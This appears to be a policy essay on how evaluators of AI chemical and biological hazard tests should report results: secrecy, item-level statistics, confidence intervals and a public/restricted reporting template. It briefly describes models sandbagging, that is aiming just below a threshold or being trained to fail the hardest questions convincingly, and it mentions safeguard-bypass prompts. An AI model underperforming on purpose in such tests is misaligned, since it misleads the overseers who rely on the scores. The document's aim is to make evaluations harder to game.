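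Trials would be most useful to evaluators if they showed whether hazard scores predict uplift. Researchers could give different groups of novices models that scored 30%, 50% and 70% on the secret test. If novices with the higher-scoring models did much better, evaluators would have some of the predictive evidence that supports exam scores. Until someone does this, an evaluator should say that its threshold depends on expert judgement.

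### How much should an evaluator publish?

Truong and colleagues would keep a test's content private but publish its design, which they take to include what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their argument for secrecy comes partly from economics. People who know exactly how they will be judged may work on the measure and neglect everything else. In one model they discuss, an employer does better by hiding how much weight each measure gets, because workers then have to spread their effort.

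They would also keep scoring thresholds secret, but that is a bad idea for hazard tests because the public couldn't tell whether the evaluator applied the threshold or moved it afterwards. The evaluator should publish the threshold before the test and rely on the sandbagging checks to catch a model that aims just below it.

Truong and colleagues also describe how selective reporting can distort an open test. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest result. Evaluators should therefore state in a hazard report how many versions they tested.

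Jiang and colleagues want much more disclosure. They argue that total scores hide faults that only item-level data (each question with each model's answer and mark) can reveal. For example, they analysed 1,000 questions from a set meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal a wolf fears, and found three clusters that matched the animal in the correct answer. Models' scores therefore seemed to depend partly on which animals the models tended to name, as well as on their ability to deduce.

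They also analyzed results from 66 models on 567 questions from MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge. On some questions, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. Such a question may have a wrong answer key, which you couldn't detect from total scores. Their public collection, OpenEval, holds more than 225,000 items and 8 million responses.

Jiang and colleagues oppose encrypting benchmarks to prevent contamination, because they think openness would help more researchers detect contamination. That may be right for arithmetic, but it can't justify publishing questions that would help someone grow a pathogen. An evaluator could publish the pattern of right and wrong answers without the questions, as NAEP does with its item parameters. Outsiders could then find the three clusters in the deduction test, but somebody would have to read the questions to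 discover that the clusters came from the animals.

Sometimes a small summary of the item-level data is enough to compare two models. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and another gets 70. If we know only the totals, the difference has a standard error of 6.7 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the evaluator also publishes two counts, which reveal nothing about any question: the second model got 12 questions right that the first got wrong, and the first got 2 right that the second got wrong. The standard error then falls to 3.6 points, and the difference is 2.8 standard errors.

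The international network left this question open in 2025 but now takes a position between these two. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a later contribution from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, methods of bypassing safeguards and questions that could end up in training data. It distinguishes between trusted bodies such as governments, the public, and developers, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. It also recommends that evaluators who keep their questions secret still explain how they made and validated them, and disclose their ties to the developer.

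ISED also wants a confidence interval with almost every result. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval for its score is 74% to 89%. But the network's guide on automated tests doesn't cover how to interpret results or run uplift studies, the two areas where a hazard evaluator most needs help.

### What developers have left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a more specific checklist of 28 criteria. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were each fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation,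 or a statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Some of the omissions affected how readers would understand the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models picked one answer per question. When SecureBio later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

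Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. A score of 60% on a test of that length has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, even if the questions are unrelated. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts, reasoning or plans. They suggest that one example, redacted if necessary, would have helped readers a great deal.

### What the statistics could give away

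Statistics about a hazardous test can be dangerous even if the questions stay secret. Suppose an evaluator reports a model's scores on five stages of an attack as 85%, 80%, 30%, 90% and 75%. An attacker would learn which model to use, which stages it could help with, and that the third stage would call for a human expert. Evaluators should therefore share scores for individual stages only with vetted reviewers.

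Those reviewers do need them, because the 72% average hides the most important result. If every stage is necessary, a model that fails at one may be much less dangerous than its average suggests. A later model that scored 70% on every stage would have a lower average but could be more dangerous. The public report could say that the first model was weak on at least one necessary stage, without naming the stage.

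Item statistics can also reveal which subjects models are weak in. NIST's analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, showed that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for them. Publishing this is harmless for a general science test, but a similar breakdown of a weapons test would show attackers which subjects they couldn't rely on a model for.

Developers could learn even more, because they may have logs of the questions. Suppose an evaluator publishes whether a commercial model got each of 100 four-option questions right, in the order it asked them. The developer can match this list to its logs. If the model got 60 right, the developer learns the correct answers to those and can rule out one option on each of the other 40. Results for a second model would reveal the correct answers to many of the 40. The evaluator could shuffle the list, but a developer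 with several models in the results might still be able to match some questions by their pattern of right and wrong answers.

A developer that knew each item's difficulty could also train a model to fail convincingly by getting the hardest questions wrong first. The public needs to know only that the test has enough questions with difficulty near the threshold. An evaluator can show this with a chart of difficulties that doesn't identify the items, and give the full table to reviewers.

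### A reporting template

The template below uses three labels. Anyone can read a *public* field. Only vetted outside reviewers can read a *restricted* one. The evaluator keeps a *withheld* field to itself but tells readers that it exists and why it is withheld.

For restricted fields, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that an independent body, such as an AI security institute, read the details and contribute a statement to the public report. The body should state what it checked, because readers learn much more from "We read 30 randomly chosen questions and found two errors" than from "We reviewed the test."

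A public entry for the score might read: "The model scored 60% on 100 questions, which fall into 20 groups of related items. The 95% interval for questions of this kind is 46% to 74%. We ran the test once, with safeguards off, and dropped no questions."

| Field | What to report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The type of harm and the type of user, in general terms | Public |
| Detailed blueprint | The number of questions on each hazardous topic | Restricted |
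| Interests | Who paid for, wrote, ran and marked the test, and what the developer saw | Public |
| Questions | Their number, format and grouping, and how experts reviewed them | Public |
| Sampled questions | Full text, scoring rules and the model's answers, for questions the reviewers pick | Restricted |
| Reserve questions | Full text of questions no model has seen | Withheld |
| Disguised questions | The wording that makes them look like ordinary requests | Withheld |
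| Model | The exact version, its safeguards, and how many versions the evaluator tested | Public |
| Elicitation | Tools, attempts, extra training, staff hours and the score after each round | Public |
| Safeguard bypasses | Prompts that got past the model's safeguards | Restricted |
| Marking | Who or what marked the answers, how often markers agreed, and how refusals counted | Public |
| Score | The result, its 95% interval, the number of runs and what the interval covers | Public |
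| Scores by topic | Results for each stage or hazardous subject | Restricted |
| Comparison | Experts' scores, who the experts were and how their test differed | Public |
| Threshold | The score that triggers action, published before the test | Public |
| Dropped questions | The number, the reasons and the score with and without them | Public |
| Difficulty | A chart of item difficulties, without topics or positions | Public |
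| Item table | Each item's topic and statistics, and each model's results on it | Restricted |
| Leak checks | The gap between old and new questions, with its interval | Public |
| Links to earlier tests | The method of comparison and the error it adds | Public |
| Surrogates | How well they predict the secret score, including the typical error | Public |
| Evidence of real-world effect | Results of uplift trials, or a statement that there are none | Public |
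| Disagreements | Reviewers' objections, with dangerous details removed | Public |
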